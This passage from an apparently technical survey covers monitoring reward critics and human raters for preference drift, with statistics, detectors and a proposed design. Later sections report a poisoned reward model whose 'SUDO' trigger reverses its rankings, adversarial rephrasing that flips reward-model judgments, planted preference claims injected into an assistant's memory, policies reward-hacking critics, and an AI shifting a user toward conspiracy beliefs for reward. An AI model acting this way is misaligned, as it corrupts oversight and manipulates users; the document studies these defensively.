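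The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict than Bonferroni because it limits the expected share of alarms that are false, rather than the chance of any false alarm. It sorts the 20 groups from smallest to largest p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if nothing has changed. It then flags every group up to and including the last one whose p-value is at most its rank × 5% / 20. If the three smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.004 and 0.006 and the rest are large, it flags three groups, while Bonferroni flags only the first.

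Testing repeatedly causes the same problem. If a single group is tested every week at the 5% level, and the tests are independent, there is a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Cumulative sums have this problem too. If they produce one false alarm every 60 periods for each group, they produce one every three periods across 20 groups. The developer should decide how many false alarms the whole program can tolerate, simulate the program on ratings from a stable period, and raise the thresholds until the false alarm rate is within that limit.

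A problem that is easier to overlook is that several ratings from one person are not independent, because that person's habits affect all of them. Suppose 51 new people each period make 30 comparisons each, for a total of 1,530. If the correlation between one person's results is 0.1, the variance of the average is 1 + 29 × 0.1 = 3.9 times what it would be if the comparisons were independent. The 1,530 comparisons then give only as much information as about 390 independent ones, and a test that ignores the correlation has a false-alarm rate of 32% instead of 5%.

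Having the same people rate again removes their stable habits from the comparison. But one person's changes may be related across pairs, so the developer should still estimate uncertainty by resampling people rather than single ratings. Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) did this in *HorizonBench*, which includes a study of how everyday preferences change.

### Changes over weeks and years

In that study, 160 people rated 52 everyday preferences, such as those for spicy food or taking risks, in seven surveys over 13 weeks. In each survey they also described an event they expected in the next two weeks and rated six preferences the event might affect. After 17.5% of the events that took place, between two and five of the six ratings had changed by at least three points on a seven-point scale.

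This figure does not account for ratings that would have changed without any event. The share rises to 70% with a cutoff of one point instead of three. Li and colleagues also recorded planned events that participants canceled or postponed, and the ratings linked to those events would make a useful comparison. The study did not involve AI responses, but 87% of the participants worked in data annotation or AI training, so they resemble professional raters more than the general public.

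In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) had 63 researchers rate AI-generated research ideas in two rounds, a median of 23 days apart, and included the same human-written idea in both. Scores for the repeated idea were so noisy that one person's score would have to move by about 4.4 points on a ten-point scale to be confidently called a change. The average rose by 0.44 points (95% interval −0.12 to 1.01), so the group's standards may not have changed at all. Detecting a shift of that size with 80% power would take about 200 people.

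The repeated idea still changed the study's conclusion. After the first round, Zhang and colleagues tuned an automated evaluator to the researchers' ratings and used it to pick the ideas for the second round. The new ideas appeared to be better, but the gain disappeared once the analysis adjusted for the change in the repeated idea's scores. A correction based on one noisy item is unreliable, so the tuning may have helped. With more repeated ideas, they could have measured the change in standards more precisely.

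Ratings can also change because people learn something. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026), participants often revised their ratings of AI answers after acting on them, especially for accuracy and relevance. Someone who lowers their rating of a recipe after finding that it doesn't work still wants the same thing from a recipe. If a developer collects ratings immediately after each answer in one period and a week after each answer in the next, this learning can look like preference drift.

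Kirk and colleagues ran the longest follow-up on preferences about AI behavior. In 2023, participants in PRISM, one of the datasets used to test the low-rank critics, wrote statements of how an AI model should behave and rated responses from 21 models. About 22 months later, 530 of them reread their statements, and 92% agreed that these still represented their preferences. When given the chance to edit the text, 47% did, mostly making small changes. The only theme that became significantly more common was a wish for personalized guidance, which rose from 42% to 50% of participants. Over the same period, the share who used AI models daily rose from 5% to 32%.

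This suggests that people's broad wishes are fairly stable, although showing people their own words and asking whether they still agree encourages them to say yes. People's choices may also change even when their stated wishes don't. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analyzed the 2023 data and found that people's stated priorities did not predict how much they rewarded longer answers. The typical participant had only six conversations, too few to estimate that person's tastes reliably. Differences between two such estimates over time would mostly reflect estimation error.

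Kirk and colleagues provide some indirect evidence about choices. They fine-tuned a Llama model on all participants' pooled ratings from 2023, then had returning participants compare the first responses of four models in 2025. The participants chose the fine-tuned model 28.5% of the time and the original 22.0% of the time, so the old ratings were still useful nearly two years later, though part of the advantage came from longer answers. A version adapted to each person won 31.8% of the time, but its lead over the pooled version was barely distinguishable from chance, so the result provides little evidence about whether individual tastes lasted.

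None of these studies showed people the same pair of AI responses again after months or years. PRISM's original responses and ratings are public, and hundreds of its participants have already returned once, so researchers could ask these people to judge some of the 2023 responses again. Repeating a few pairs within the new session would measure the noise floor, which is how often people's judgments differ even when little time has passed.

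## Monitoring disagreement among the critics

Asking people to judge the same pairs repeatedly is slow and expensive. Comparing the critics is cheap because they can score thousands of responses without new ratings. A change in the groups' preferences may change how much their critics disagree, depending on how recently the developer trained the critics.

### Ways to measure disagreement

One measure is the variance of the critics' scores for the same response. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, first put the scores on a common scale and then average the squared distances from the mean:

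normalized score = (raw score − critic's mean) / critic's scale

disagreement = average over critics of (normalized score − mean normalized score)²

Each critic's mean and scale come from a separate set of calibration data. For monitoring, the developer should keep them fixed, because recalculating them every period would hide a change in how widely a critic's scores vary. Fixed constants don't remove the prompt-specific offsets described earlier. If one of two critics scores every response to a prompt two points higher than the other does, every response has a variance of 1, even though the critics agree on how the responses compare. Subtracting each critic's average score for the prompt removes this offset.

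Liu and colleagues, who dropped disputed responses from training, measured disagreement by dividing the gap between the highest and lowest ratings by the largest possible gap. On a five-point scale, ratings of 2 and 4 give a disagreement of 0.5. The formula requires a fixed range, which reward critics' scores usually don't have. Even with many critics, the result depends only on the highest and lowest scores.

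The share of response pairs that two critics order differently can be measured even if the critics score on different scales. Kendall's τ, the rank correlation introduced earlier, equals 1 − 2 × this share. Both measures count a reversed near-tie as much as a reversed strong preference. A developer who finds this too noisy can convert each critic's score gap to a predicted probability and average the absolute differences between the two critics' probabilities. If one critic predicts 51% and the other 49%, the pair then counts as a difference of only two percentage points.

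For the five critics that scored X, Y and Z in the earlier example, the measures are:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Variance of the scores | 0.004 for X, 2.25 for Y, 1.00 for Z |
| Highest score minus lowest | 0.2 for X, 3.8 for Y, 2.6 for Z |
| Share of pairs ordered differently, averaged over all pairs of critics | 40% |
| Kendall's τ, averaged the same way | 0.2 |

The 40% comes entirely from critic 5, which reverses the others' ranking of every pair of responses, while the other four critics agree on every pair. An average can't show this, so the developer should keep the full matrix of disagreement rates, with one entry for each pair of critics. The average can also stay the same while the groups realign. Suppose four critics each disagree with one another on 20% of response pairs. If the first three converge until they disagree with one another on 8%, while each one's disagreement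 with the fourth rises to 32%, the average is still 20%.

Halpern and colleagues calculated such a matrix of rank correlations between their critics, but only for a single point in time, and the critics don't correspond to groups of raters. Their disagreement score compares a critic with people, so it can detect a change in the raters, but it requires new ratings.

### What frozen critics can detect

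A frozen critic, one that the developer has stopped training, always gives the same response the same score, even if its raters' preferences have changed. The disagreement among frozen critics on a fixed probe set is therefore constant and can't reveal a change in preferences. If the disagreement does change, the likely cause is a software fault, such as someone loading the wrong version of a critic, so the probe set is useful for testing the monitoring system.

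On live traffic, disagreement among frozen critics changes only when the prompts or the responses change. Eisenstein and colleagues, for example, saw growing disagreement during reinforcement learning. They measured it every 2,000 training steps on five new summaries per prompt, and it was most pronounced when the KL penalty was weak and the critics came from different pretraining runs.

This kind of alarm is still useful because critics tend to become less accurate on unfamiliar material. *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (LeVine, Pikus and colleagues, 2023) found that a reward model lost accuracy on unfamiliar prompts and lost more on unfamiliar responses. A developer should therefore record disagreement separately for each version of the policy, since a new version can change all the responses at once.

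Disagreement depends on more than how unfamiliar the responses are. When Sahoo and colleagues compared three policies, the critics disagreed most about the policy whose responses were closest to their training data and least about the one whose responses were furthest from it. Three policies are too few to establish a pattern, but the result is a reason not to treat low disagreement as proof that the responses are familiar.

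When the critics represent different groups, their disagreement on live traffic mixes model error with real differences in taste. A developer can separate the two by training a second critic on each group's ratings with a different random seed. Disagreement between two critics trained on the same ratings can't come from a difference between groups. The extra critics can take very little compute. The ten critics that Banerjee and colleagues compared were output layers on one copy of Gemma-2B-it, with only 2,048 trainable parameters each. But comparing critics built on the same model can't reveal that model's errors.

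### Refitting the critics each period

To make the critics reflect current preferences, the developer has to refit them in each period on fresh ratings, which contain information about the raters that frozen critics can't have. *Moral Change or Noise?* cites simulations in which a policy trained on an outdated critic failed in the expected ways, including reward hacking.

Refitting also introduces differences unrelated to preferences. *Reward Model Perspectives (2025)* compared reward models' opinions with those of demographic groups and found that the choice of reward model had the largest effect on how closely the two matched. A developer who switches to a new base model between periods could easily mistake the effect of the switch for a change in the raters' preferences. The base model and training settings, like the wording of the questions, should therefore stay the same. If the developer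 has to replace the base model, training both the old and the new one on the same period's ratings shows how much of the difference comes from the model.

Keeping the shared reward functions fixed and refitting only the raters' weights takes less compute, and the low-rank model that Freedman uses makes this possible. Refitting the weights is a convex problem, so it has no false optima, and differences between random seeds mostly disappear. However, the weights can only show changes that the shared functions can express. If a group starts to care about whether answers cite sources, and none of the functions rewards citations, the weights may hardly change. Falling accuracy on the group's held-out ratings would be a better sign of such a change.

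Disagreement among the critics can stay at the same level while every group's preferences change, even if the critics are refitted. Suppose each pair in a probe set contains a formal and a casual response. Group A's critic ranks the formal response higher in 70% of pairs. Group B's critic does so in 30%, all of them among group A's 70%, so the two critics order 40% of pairs differently. A year later, both groups like formality less. The refitted critics rank the formal response higher in 50% and 10% of pairs, and the 10% again falls within the 50%, so they still order 40% of pairs differently.

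Comparing each critic with its own earlier version reveals the shift. If each critic's new set of pairs lies inside its old one, and group A's new set contains group B's old one, the full matrix is:

| | A, year 1 | B, year 1 | A, year 2 | B, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, year 1 | 0% | 40% | 20% | 60% |
| B, year 1 | 40% | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| A, year 2 | 20% | 20% | 0% | 40% |
| B, year 2 | 60% | 20% | 40% | 0% |

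Each group's critic now reverses 20% of its own earlier rankings, although the disagreement between the groups hasn't changed.

The variance also misses changes that all the critics share. If every critic's score for formal responses drops by one point, the distances between their scores stay the same. Afrin and Shihab prove that no calculation using only the critics' scores can distinguish an error they all share from a real difference in quality, because adding the same quantity to every score doesn't affect the disagreement. Detecting shared errors requires an outside measure of quality or further assumptions about the errors.

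That outside measure needs checking too. If a developer uses a stronger model in place of human judgments, random errors in that model's scores look exactly like an error that all the critics share. Afrin and Shihab's solution is to use two outside measures and keep only what they have in common. The two measures must have independent errors, which rules out using two closely related language models.

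Comparing a critic with an earlier version can show that its rankings have changed, but not whether its raters' preferences have, so finding the cause of an alarm is a separate task. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data (2026)* points out that if raters' state of mind changes for a long period and pushes judgments in one direction, averaging more ratings won't remove the effect.

Scoring more responses doesn't make up for having few ratings. If a developer refits two critics on 500 comparisons each, the sampling error in those comparisons affects every ranking the critics produce, even if they rank a million pairs. A developer who resamples raters to estimate the uncertainty therefore needs to refit both critics on each new sample.

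### Disagreement alarms for ordinary classifiers

Most research on this kind of monitoring concerns classifiers, models that assign inputs to categories, and is motivated by the cost of labels. Sethi and Kantardzic (2017), in *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data*, calculate that having people label 0.5% of each day's tweets would cost $50,000 a day, at 50 tweets per dollar.

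Monitoring only the inputs for changes causes many false alarms. Sethi and Kantardzic give an example in which the same change in the data ruins one classifier and leaves another unaffected, because the two rely on different features. They therefore track margin density, the share of inputs on which the classifier is unsure. For an ensemble, these are the inputs on which its members' predictions conflict. On ten datasets, the method caused far fewer false alarms than monitoring the inputs alone, and it performed about as well as a detector with access to every label.

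Sethi and Kantardzic describe margin density as an indirect way to track changes in the correct labels. It works only when the inputs change too, the limit noted earlier for any monitor that uses no new labels.

Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, developed a more elaborate method called D3M. It looks for alternative predictions that would have been plausible on the old data but contradict the classifier on the new data. If there are many, the training data did not settle what the right answers are for the new inputs. D3M has three steps:

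1. **Train.** The classifier's last layer produces a probability distribution over output scores instead of a single set of scores. The average prediction serves as the base model.
2. **Calibrate.** The developer draws a batch of held-out inputs, samples many alternative sets of predictions for them, and records the highest rate at which any set contradicts the base model. Repeating this with many batches gives a reference distribution of highest rates.
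3. **Deploy.** The developer does the same with a batch of new inputs. For a 10% false-alarm rate, the alarm goes off if the highest rate is at or above the 90th percentile of the reference distribution.

The last step needs neither labels nor the original training data, which matters to hospitals and others that can't keep sensitive records on every device.

The method's guarantees apply to an idealized version with two categories, which searches through every model with a low enough training error instead of sampling predictions. With a target false-alarm rate of α, the true rate is at most

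α + (1 − α) × O(e^(d − n × ε₀²))

where n is the number of training examples, d measures how flexible the class of models is, and ε₀ is a safety margin between measured and true error. For a linear layer on 2,048 features, d is about 2,048. If ε₀ is 0.05, the exponent is negative only when there are more than about 820,000 training examples. The largest of the four preference datasets that Halpern and colleagues used has 263,256 pairs, so the guarantee would mean little for a typical reward critic.

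The number of new inputs needed to detect a harmful change is roughly proportional to

1 / (ξ − 2 × base model's error rate)²

where ξ is the largest increase in disagreement between the base model and any alternative that fits the old data. If ξ is 0.3, a base model with a 10% error rate needs four times as many inputs as one with a 5% error rate, and at 15% the guarantee disappears. Reward critics often mispredict 25–40% of individual choices. Much of that is noise in the ratings, which the theory leaves out by assuming one correct label for every input.

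Nguyen and colleagues prove that a large enough rise in disagreement implies a rise in error only if the rule that determines the correct labels stays the same. Preference drift is a change in that rule, so D3M isn't guaranteed to detect it, though it can still warn when a critic is given responses it can't judge reliably.

Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on three datasets in which a known change had made the classifier worse. The table gives the share of changes detected from batches of 10, 20 and 50 inputs, with the false-alarm rate set at 10%. Detectron, an earlier method, trains new models to contradict the old one.

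| Method | Heart disease | Everyday photographs | Tissue images |
|---|---|---|---|
| D3M | 38%, 25%, 69% | 40%, 45%, 74% | 89%, 93%, 99% |
| Detectron | 24%, 57%, 82% | 37%, 54%, 83% | 97%, 100%, 96% |
| Ordinary ensemble | 13%, 32%, 64% | 33%, 52%, 68% | 14%, 26%, 82% |

D3M is competitive with Detectron but not clearly better. Its main advantages are that, once deployed, it needs no training data or further training. It is also erratic. On the heart disease data, its detection rate for batches of 20 had a standard deviation of 28 points across ten runs, which is larger than the average rate.

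A test on hospital records was more encouraging. Nguyen and colleagues trained a model on data from before 2018 to predict deaths within 14 days, then monitored it with D3M over later half-year periods. The model's accuracy barely fell, and D3M caused few false alarms. When they trained a model on adults aged 18–52 and applied it to other age groups, its accuracy fell sharply and D3M detected the change.

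### A test on changing data streams

Frozen classifiers are only part of the story, since a developer can also let an ensemble keep learning while monitoring it. Neves, Lourenço and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls of Unlabeled Disagreement-Based Drift Detection in Streaming Tree Ensembles*, tested this with ensembles of 100 classifiers and two categories. For each new batch of data, their algorithm does the following:

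1. Split the batch into an earlier part and a later part.
2. Have the ensemble predict a label for every input, then flip labels so that the data contradict what the ensemble has learned.
3. Make two copies of the ensemble, and train one on the earlier part and the other on the later part.
4. In each copy, calculate how often every two classifiers disagree.
5. Compare the two sets of disagreement rates with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which checks whether two samples come from the same distribution. If it finds a difference, report a change.

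The idea is that contradictory labels affect the ensemble differently when the data have changed. Training the ensemble apparently required labels, because the algorithm trains harder on new examples when the ensemble's current error rate is high, and calculating that rate requires correct answers. In this respect, the test is more like monitoring refitted critics than frozen ones.

The researchers generated artificial data streams, each with 90,000 examples and five changes. They compared the method with detectors that use labels to track errors, including the ADWIN and Page–Hinkley detectors described earlier, and with detectors that use only the inputs. The table shows results for abrupt changes in four of the streams. Each cell gives the average number of examples before detection, followed by the number of false alarms.

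| Detector | SEA0 | SEA1 | Hyp0 | Hyp1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement, neural networks | 365 (1) | 980 (0) | 685 (1) | 490 (0) |
| Disagreement, decision trees | 2,025 (0) | 1,775 (6) | 1,400 (17) | 2,000 (18) |
| ADWIN, with labels | 320 (2) | 1,680 (0) | 190 (6) | 360 (3) |
| Page–Hinkley, with labels | 249 (1) | 144 (0) | 152 (7) | 170 (8) |
| BNDM, inputs only | 173 (0) | 186 (3) | 1,893 (40) | 1,893 (40) |
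| D3, inputs only | 728 (44) | 583 (50) | 1,036 (53) | 1,005 (56) |

With neural networks, the method was usually slower than Page–Hinkley but caused few false alarms. It did relatively better on gradual changes, which it detected sooner than ADWIN in all ten streams with published results, although it caused 24 false alarms and ADWIN caused 12. The results table doesn't include the number of changes each detector missed, so a short delay doesn't prove that a detector was reliable.

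With decision trees, the method was slow and often raised false alarms. Neves and colleagues attribute this to the trees' rigidity. Unlike a neural network, which can adjust all its parameters, a tree of this kind learns mainly by adding branches and rarely revises old ones, so training it on contradictory labels changes its predictions too little, or too haphazardly, to be informative.

Reward critics are neural networks, which favors the method. But a critic that trains only a small output layer on top of a fixed model may also be too rigid. Nguyen and colleagues had a similar problem with D3M. Only the last layer of their model varied, so the sampled predictions mostly agreed with the base model, and the researchers had to add randomness to get useful disagreement. Before using either method, a developer should check that it can detect a change introduced on purpose.

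### A monitoring design

Nobody appears to have directly tested disagreement monitoring on reward critics trained on separate rater groups and published the results, so the design below is an untested proposal. Researchers could test it with any preference dataset that identifies its raters. They would train a critic for each group, replace some of a group's raters after a chosen date with people who have different preferences, and measure how long the alarm takes to detect the change and how often it goes off when nothing has changed.

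The closest working example is a Netflix system described in *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026). It used language models to judge short texts explaining why the service recommends a title. Each week, at least three people reviewed each of about 300 explanations. The sample had fixed proportions of explanations that the judges had accepted, sent back for revision or rejected, and it favored new titles, where problems were most likely to appear first.

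Kong and colleagues scored both the judge and each rater against the raters' majority verdict. They set an alarm to go off if the judge scored more than two standard deviations below the average rater, and ran the test separately for new titles. A person had to approve any retrained judge before it went live. No alarm went off during the five-week trial, so the trial doesn't show whether the system would catch a real problem. The reviewers did notice several recurring flaws that barely affected the scores, such as comparisons between stand-up specials from very different cultures.

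Basing the threshold on how much the raters' scores vary keeps hard samples from causing false alarms, but it also makes the test more lenient when raters are careless or divided. The judge must reach 75% if three raters score 90%, 85% and 80%, but only 50% if they score 95%, 80% and 65%. If the raters come from groups that want different things, a single pooled threshold could become so low that it never triggers an alarm, so each group should have its own threshold.

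For every rating, the developer should store the rater's pseudonym and group, the date, the exact question, the prompt, both responses and their order, and the policy version. For every score, the developer should store the critic's version and the constants used to normalize the score. Without these records, nobody can later rule out a change in the questions or the software.

**What to compare.** The design uses three comparisons:

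| Comparison | How often | What can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen critics with one another, on live traffic | Weekly | New kinds of prompts or responses |
| Refitted critics with one another, on the probe set | Quarterly | Groups' judgments moving apart or together |
| Each refitted critic with its earlier versions, on the probe set | Quarterly | A group's judgments changing, even if all groups change together |

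The frequencies are only suggestions. A quarterly refit can't reveal a change until the next round of ratings, so a developer who needs to react within a month has to pay for monthly ratings. Weekly samples of live traffic should have a fixed size and mix of topics, or a week with unusually many medical questions could look like a new disagreement.

To catch slow changes, the developer should compare each refitted critic with its first version as well as the previous one. If a critic reverses 3% of its rankings every quarter and none of them reverse back, 24% will differ from the first version after two years. For live traffic, the developer can compare the most recent week with a fixed reference month, or use a cumulative-sum detector.

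The baseline should show how much two refitted critics differ when preferences haven't changed. One way to measure this is to collect twice the usual number of ratings in the first period, split each group's raters at random into two halves, and train a critic on each half. Repeating the split many times shows the range of differences that arise by chance. If the same people rate in every period, two rounds of ratings a few days apart make a better baseline, because splitting the raters adds differences between people that won't affect later comparisons.

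**Thresholds.** Each comparison needs its own threshold, because small groups produce noisier critics. Here is an invented example with a large group A and a small group B, showing the share of probe pairs that the two critics order differently:

| Comparison | Typical by chance | Alarm | This quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| A now and A at the start | 12% | Above 16% | 21% |
| B now and B at the start | 18% | Above 26% | 22% |
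| A now and B now | 40% | Below 33% or above 47% | 41% |

Only the first comparison triggers an alarm, although B's critic has reversed slightly more of its rankings than A's. The formula used earlier for repeated ratings gives an estimated real change of (0.21 − 0.12) / (1 − 2 × 0.12), or about 12% of A's preferences. The threshold between groups is two-sided so that it also detects convergence. If two groups have come to want the same thing, the developer may no longer need separate critics for them.

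Five groups require 15 comparisons, ten between pairs of groups and five with earlier versions, and ten groups require 55. With 15 comparisons, a Bonferroni correction would test each at 0.33% instead of 5%. Estimating the size of differences that occur so rarely by chance takes thousands of simulated refits, which is practical if each refit changes only a few weights but not if it retrains a whole model.

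**When to collect new ratings.** After an alarm, the frozen critics should first rescore the probe set to check the software. If any score has changed, the monitoring system is at fault. Otherwise, the next step depends on which comparison triggered the alarm. If the frozen critics disagree more on live traffic, raters from the affected groups should judge recent live responses. If a refitted critic differs from its earlier version, newly recruited members of that group should judge the probe set, to check that the change isn't limited to the regular raters. Retraining the policy should wait for the results.

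Most of the new ratings should go to a random sample of pairs, with some extra ratings for the pairs on which the critics disagree most. The most disputed pairs aren't representative, so they can't show how much preferences have changed overall. Afrin and Shihab also cite a 2022 study by Gleave and Irving, in which choosing comparisons by disagreement worked no better than choosing them at random, and the critics' estimated uncertainty was only weakly related to their actual errors. The scheduled ratings have to continue even when no alarm has gone off for a long time, because frozen critics can't detect a change in preferences.

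## Finding what caused an alarm

An alarm shows that something has changed, but not what. Once rescoring the probe set has ruled out a software fault, the developer has six likely causes to consider:

| Cause | Expected pattern | Check that isolates it |
|---|---|---|
| New kinds of prompts | Frozen critics disagree more on live traffic, but only on the new topics | Reweight the traffic to the old mix of topics, and have the old policy answer the new prompts |
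| Policy exploiting one critic | After a policy update, one critic's scores rise and the others' don't | Have the original raters judge the new policy's responses to old prompts |
| Changed mix of raters | Pooled results shift, but each group's refitted critic still matches its earlier version | Reweight the groups to their old shares, and have new raters judge old responses |
| Changed instructions or fatigue | Every group's ratings shift at once or become noisier | Give a random half of the raters the old instructions, and compare early with late answers in each session |
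| Poisoned feedback | A refitted critic changes sharply on one topic or phrase, and a few accounts supplied most of the relevant ratings | Refit without those accounts, and have independently recruited group members judge the same pairs |
| Real preference drift | A group's refitted critic moves away from its earlier version, and many raters contribute to the change | Have original and new members of the group judge old responses under the old instructions |

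The rows on prompts, instructions and fatigue rest on reasoning rather than experiments, and no published study seems to have tested the whole procedure.

It makes sense to start with checks that need only stored records, such as sorting the results by topic, date and policy version. Several causes can act at once, so after correcting for one, the developer should check whether the alarm would still have gone off.

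If it would, new ratings can separate most of the remaining causes. First, the original raters judge the old response pairs again. If more of their answers have changed than the noise floor explains, the cause is the raters or the rating task, not the policy. New raters then judge the same pairs. If they disagree with the original raters' current answers, the pool of raters has changed. Finally, the original raters judge responses from the new policy. If a critic still predicts 70% of their choices between old responses but only 55% between new ones, the new responses either exploit its errors or are unfamiliar to it.

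When one critic's scores rise, the policy may be exploiting that critic, or it may have learned to serve the critic's group better. Members of that group can determine which by comparing old and new responses. If all the critics share an error, as in the reward hacking experiments described earlier, the policy can exploit it without making the critics disagree, and only new ratings will reveal the error.

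Fatigue can also look like a change in taste. Tired raters may favor short answers because these are quicker to read. If the pairs come in random order and the preference for short answers grows during each session but starts low again in the next, fatigue is the more likely explanation.

Asking raters whether their preferences have changed is a weak check, because stated priorities predicted ratings poorly in the PRISM data. Specific requests are more informative. Chen and colleagues found that length had less weight in the ratings of people who had asked for brevity, even when they had made the request in a previous conversation.

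### Splitting a change into two parts

Suppose group A prefers the more concise of two answers 70% of the time and group B 30% of the time. With equal numbers of ratings from each group, the pooled figure is 50%. If group A's share of the ratings grows to 70%, the pooled figure rises to 0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 30% = 58%, even though neither group's preferences have changed. The pooled figure also rises to 58% if the shares stay equal and each group's preference for the concise answer rises by eight points, to 78% and 38%.

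The pooled figure can't distinguish these cases, but the group figures can. The sociologist Evelyn Kitagawa published a way to split such a change in 1955:

part due to the mix = sum over groups of (new share − old share) × average of the old and new rates

part due to changed judgments = sum over groups of (new rate − old rate) × average of the old and new shares

The two parts always add up to the whole change. Starting from equal groups and a pooled figure of 50%, the split gives:

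| What happened | Group A's share | A's rate | B's rate | Pooled | Due to mix | Due to judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the mix changed | 70% | 70% | 30% | 58% | +8 | 0 |
| Only judgments changed | 50% | 78% | 38% | 58% | 0 | +8 |
| Both changed | 70% | 62% | 22% | 50% | +8 | −8 |

In the last row, both groups have turned against concise answers, but the new mix of groups hides this in the pooled figure. A developer who tracks only that figure would get no alarm.

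The split can account only for groups that the developer has recorded. Suppose half of group A's ratings come from professional raters, who prefer concise answers 80% of the time, and half from other people, who prefer them 60% of the time. If the professionals' share grows to 90%, group A's rate rises from 70% to 78%, and the formula wrongly counts the rise as a change in judgments. Comparing only people who rated in both periods avoids this error, though those who stay may differ from those who leave. The group figures are also noisier than the pooled one. With 500 independent comparisons per group in each period, the measured change in a group's rate has a standard error of nearly three points.

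### Critics that reverse after harmless rewording

Rewording two responses can change how a critic ranks them, even if their content stays the same. If a new policy phrases things differently, frozen critics may rank its responses differently from equivalent old ones, which can look like a change in people's preferences.

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) tested how easily this happens in four reward models. It calls a model unstable on a pair of responses if the model ranks the better one first but reverses the order after a change that would not reverse a person's ranking. In one test, GPT-4o repeatedly rephrased the words that most affected the scores, stopping when the ranking reversed or after 15 rounds. Another test added a warning that the better response might be harmful and a line calling the worse one helpful and safe.

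On a dataset about harmlessness, rephrasing reversed 31–53% of the rankings that a model had originally got right, and the added lines reversed 27–76%. These rates come from a deliberate search for reversals, so ordinary rewording should cause fewer. The models were right on only 53–74% of the original pairs, so many of the reversed rankings may have been near-ties. Adding a warning also may not be a neutral change, since a reader might trust the response less.

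To detect reversals, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, which translates a model's internal activity into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. A small classifier that used these features identified the rephrased pairs with 92–95% accuracy, compared with 51–56% for one that used the raw activity. But when Claude did the rephrasing instead of GPT-4o, accuracy fell from 95% to 73% for the one model tested. They also trained a correction to the scores, which restored 81–100% of the rankings reversed by added lines but only 21–65% of those reversed by rephrasing.

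A developer can run a simpler check by writing several versions of each probe pair and scoring them all. If a critic's ranking changes between versions but raters' choices don't, the problem is in the critic.

### Poisoned feedback or a real change

One of the four models was trained on feedback that was 10% poisoned. Adding the word "SUDO" to the prompt reversed 92.5% of its correct rankings on the harmlessness dataset. Without that word, it was the most accurate of the four, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have exposed the attack. A developer who doesn't know the trigger can refit the critic, leaving out one batch of new accounts at a time, and look for prompts on which the rankings change sharply. This works only if some of the prompts contain the trigger.

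Attackers can also fake a change in a user's preferences. *CAPTURE* (Hossain, Shayoni and Morol, 2026) studies this problem in AI assistants that remember their users' preferences. Suppose an assistant has recorded that a user likes detailed explanations, then reads that the user wants short summaries without code. The user may have changed jobs, want short summaries only for meetings, or be joking. Or an attacker may have put the sentence in a document the assistant retrieved.

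Many systems decide by recency or by source. Hossain and colleagues prove that any rule using only the time since the old preference was last confirmed and the channel of the new claim must satisfy

share of planted claims accepted + share of genuine changes rejected ≥ 1 − δ

against the worst attacker. Here δ is the smallest total variation distance that an attacker can achieve between planted claims and genuine changes on those two features. The distance is 0 if the features have the same distribution in both cases and 1 if they never overlap. The proof is short. The left side equals 1 minus the gap between the rates at which the rule accepts genuine and planted claims, and that gap can't exceed the distance.

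For the attacks in a matched test set, the estimated distance was 0.335, so the two error rates had to add up to at least 66%. A rule that relied only on the user's own channel accepted 21% of planted claims and rejected 46% of genuine changes, for a total of 67%, almost exactly the minimum. A classifier that used the whole history reduced the total to about 33%. The theorem also shows that asking the user is better than guessing if the penalty for asking plus the error rate of the answer is below the error rate of the best guess.

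CAPTURE itself works as follows:

1. A language model extracts any claimed preference, along with its scope and how long it seems meant to last.
2. A second model, which tracks the history and the time between events, chooses whether to keep the old preference, add a new one, limit it to a context, revise it, quarantine the claim or ask the user.
3. The system stores preferences in three layers that fade at different speeds. Changing a stable preference takes repeated evidence.
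4. Quarantined claims can't affect responses, and the system drops them after 14 days if nothing confirms them.

The researchers built a benchmark of 2,400 artificial histories with stable preferences, real changes, jokes and typos, planted claims, and conflicts with safety rules. They kept 480 for testing:

| Method | Planted claims that affected a response | Genuine changes followed | False changes accepted from jokes, typos and weak evidence |
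|---|---|---|---|
| Favor recent statements | 51.6% | 85.7% | 41.2% |
| Trust only the user's channel | 20.0% | 74.1% | 19.6% |
| Transformer trained on the same labels | 15.9% | 82.1% | 12.4% |
| CAPTURE | 11.5% | 83.5% | 8.9% |

Most of the improvement over the simple rules comes from training on labeled examples, since an ordinary transformer trained on the same labels does nearly as well. When attackers could use CAPTURE's published weights to choose their wording, their success rate rose to 24.7%, compared with 22.1% against the channel rule. In a test that planted claims in the real histories of 40 people, the rates were 12% against CAPTURE and 15% against the channel rule. Chance could explain either difference. About a fifth of the successful attacks on the benchmark repeated a small shift over many turns, and Hossain and colleagues don't claim they can distinguish these from gradual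 drift.

The theorem also applies to a pool of ratings, because its proof doesn't depend on what the features are. If attackers can imitate honest accounts' age and rating speed, a filter that uses only those features must accept many false ratings or reject many honest ones. An assistant can ask its one user to confirm a change, and the theorem assumes that the attacker can't impersonate that user or alter the answer. Asking works less well in a pool, because the attackers are among the raters and can lie, so the developer has to ask independently recruited people instead.

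Quarantine is easier to copy, because the developer can keep a new account's ratings out of training until other members of the same group support them. Requiring support from the whole pool would shut out minorities.

### When the AI changed its users' preferences

Even when the ratings are honest and people have changed their minds, the AI may have caused the change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this by letting a person's reward function depend on a mental state that the AI's actions can alter.

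In the paper's main example, an AI can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who dislikes them at first and gives the first one a reward of −100. Seeing it makes him a believer, so he gives each later one +100. If the AI maximizes the rewards Bob reports at each moment, the total reward from influencing him is positive from the third step onward, even though he would originally have wanted not to be influenced. Training on his original preferences prevents this, but if he starts out as a believer, it keeps him one.

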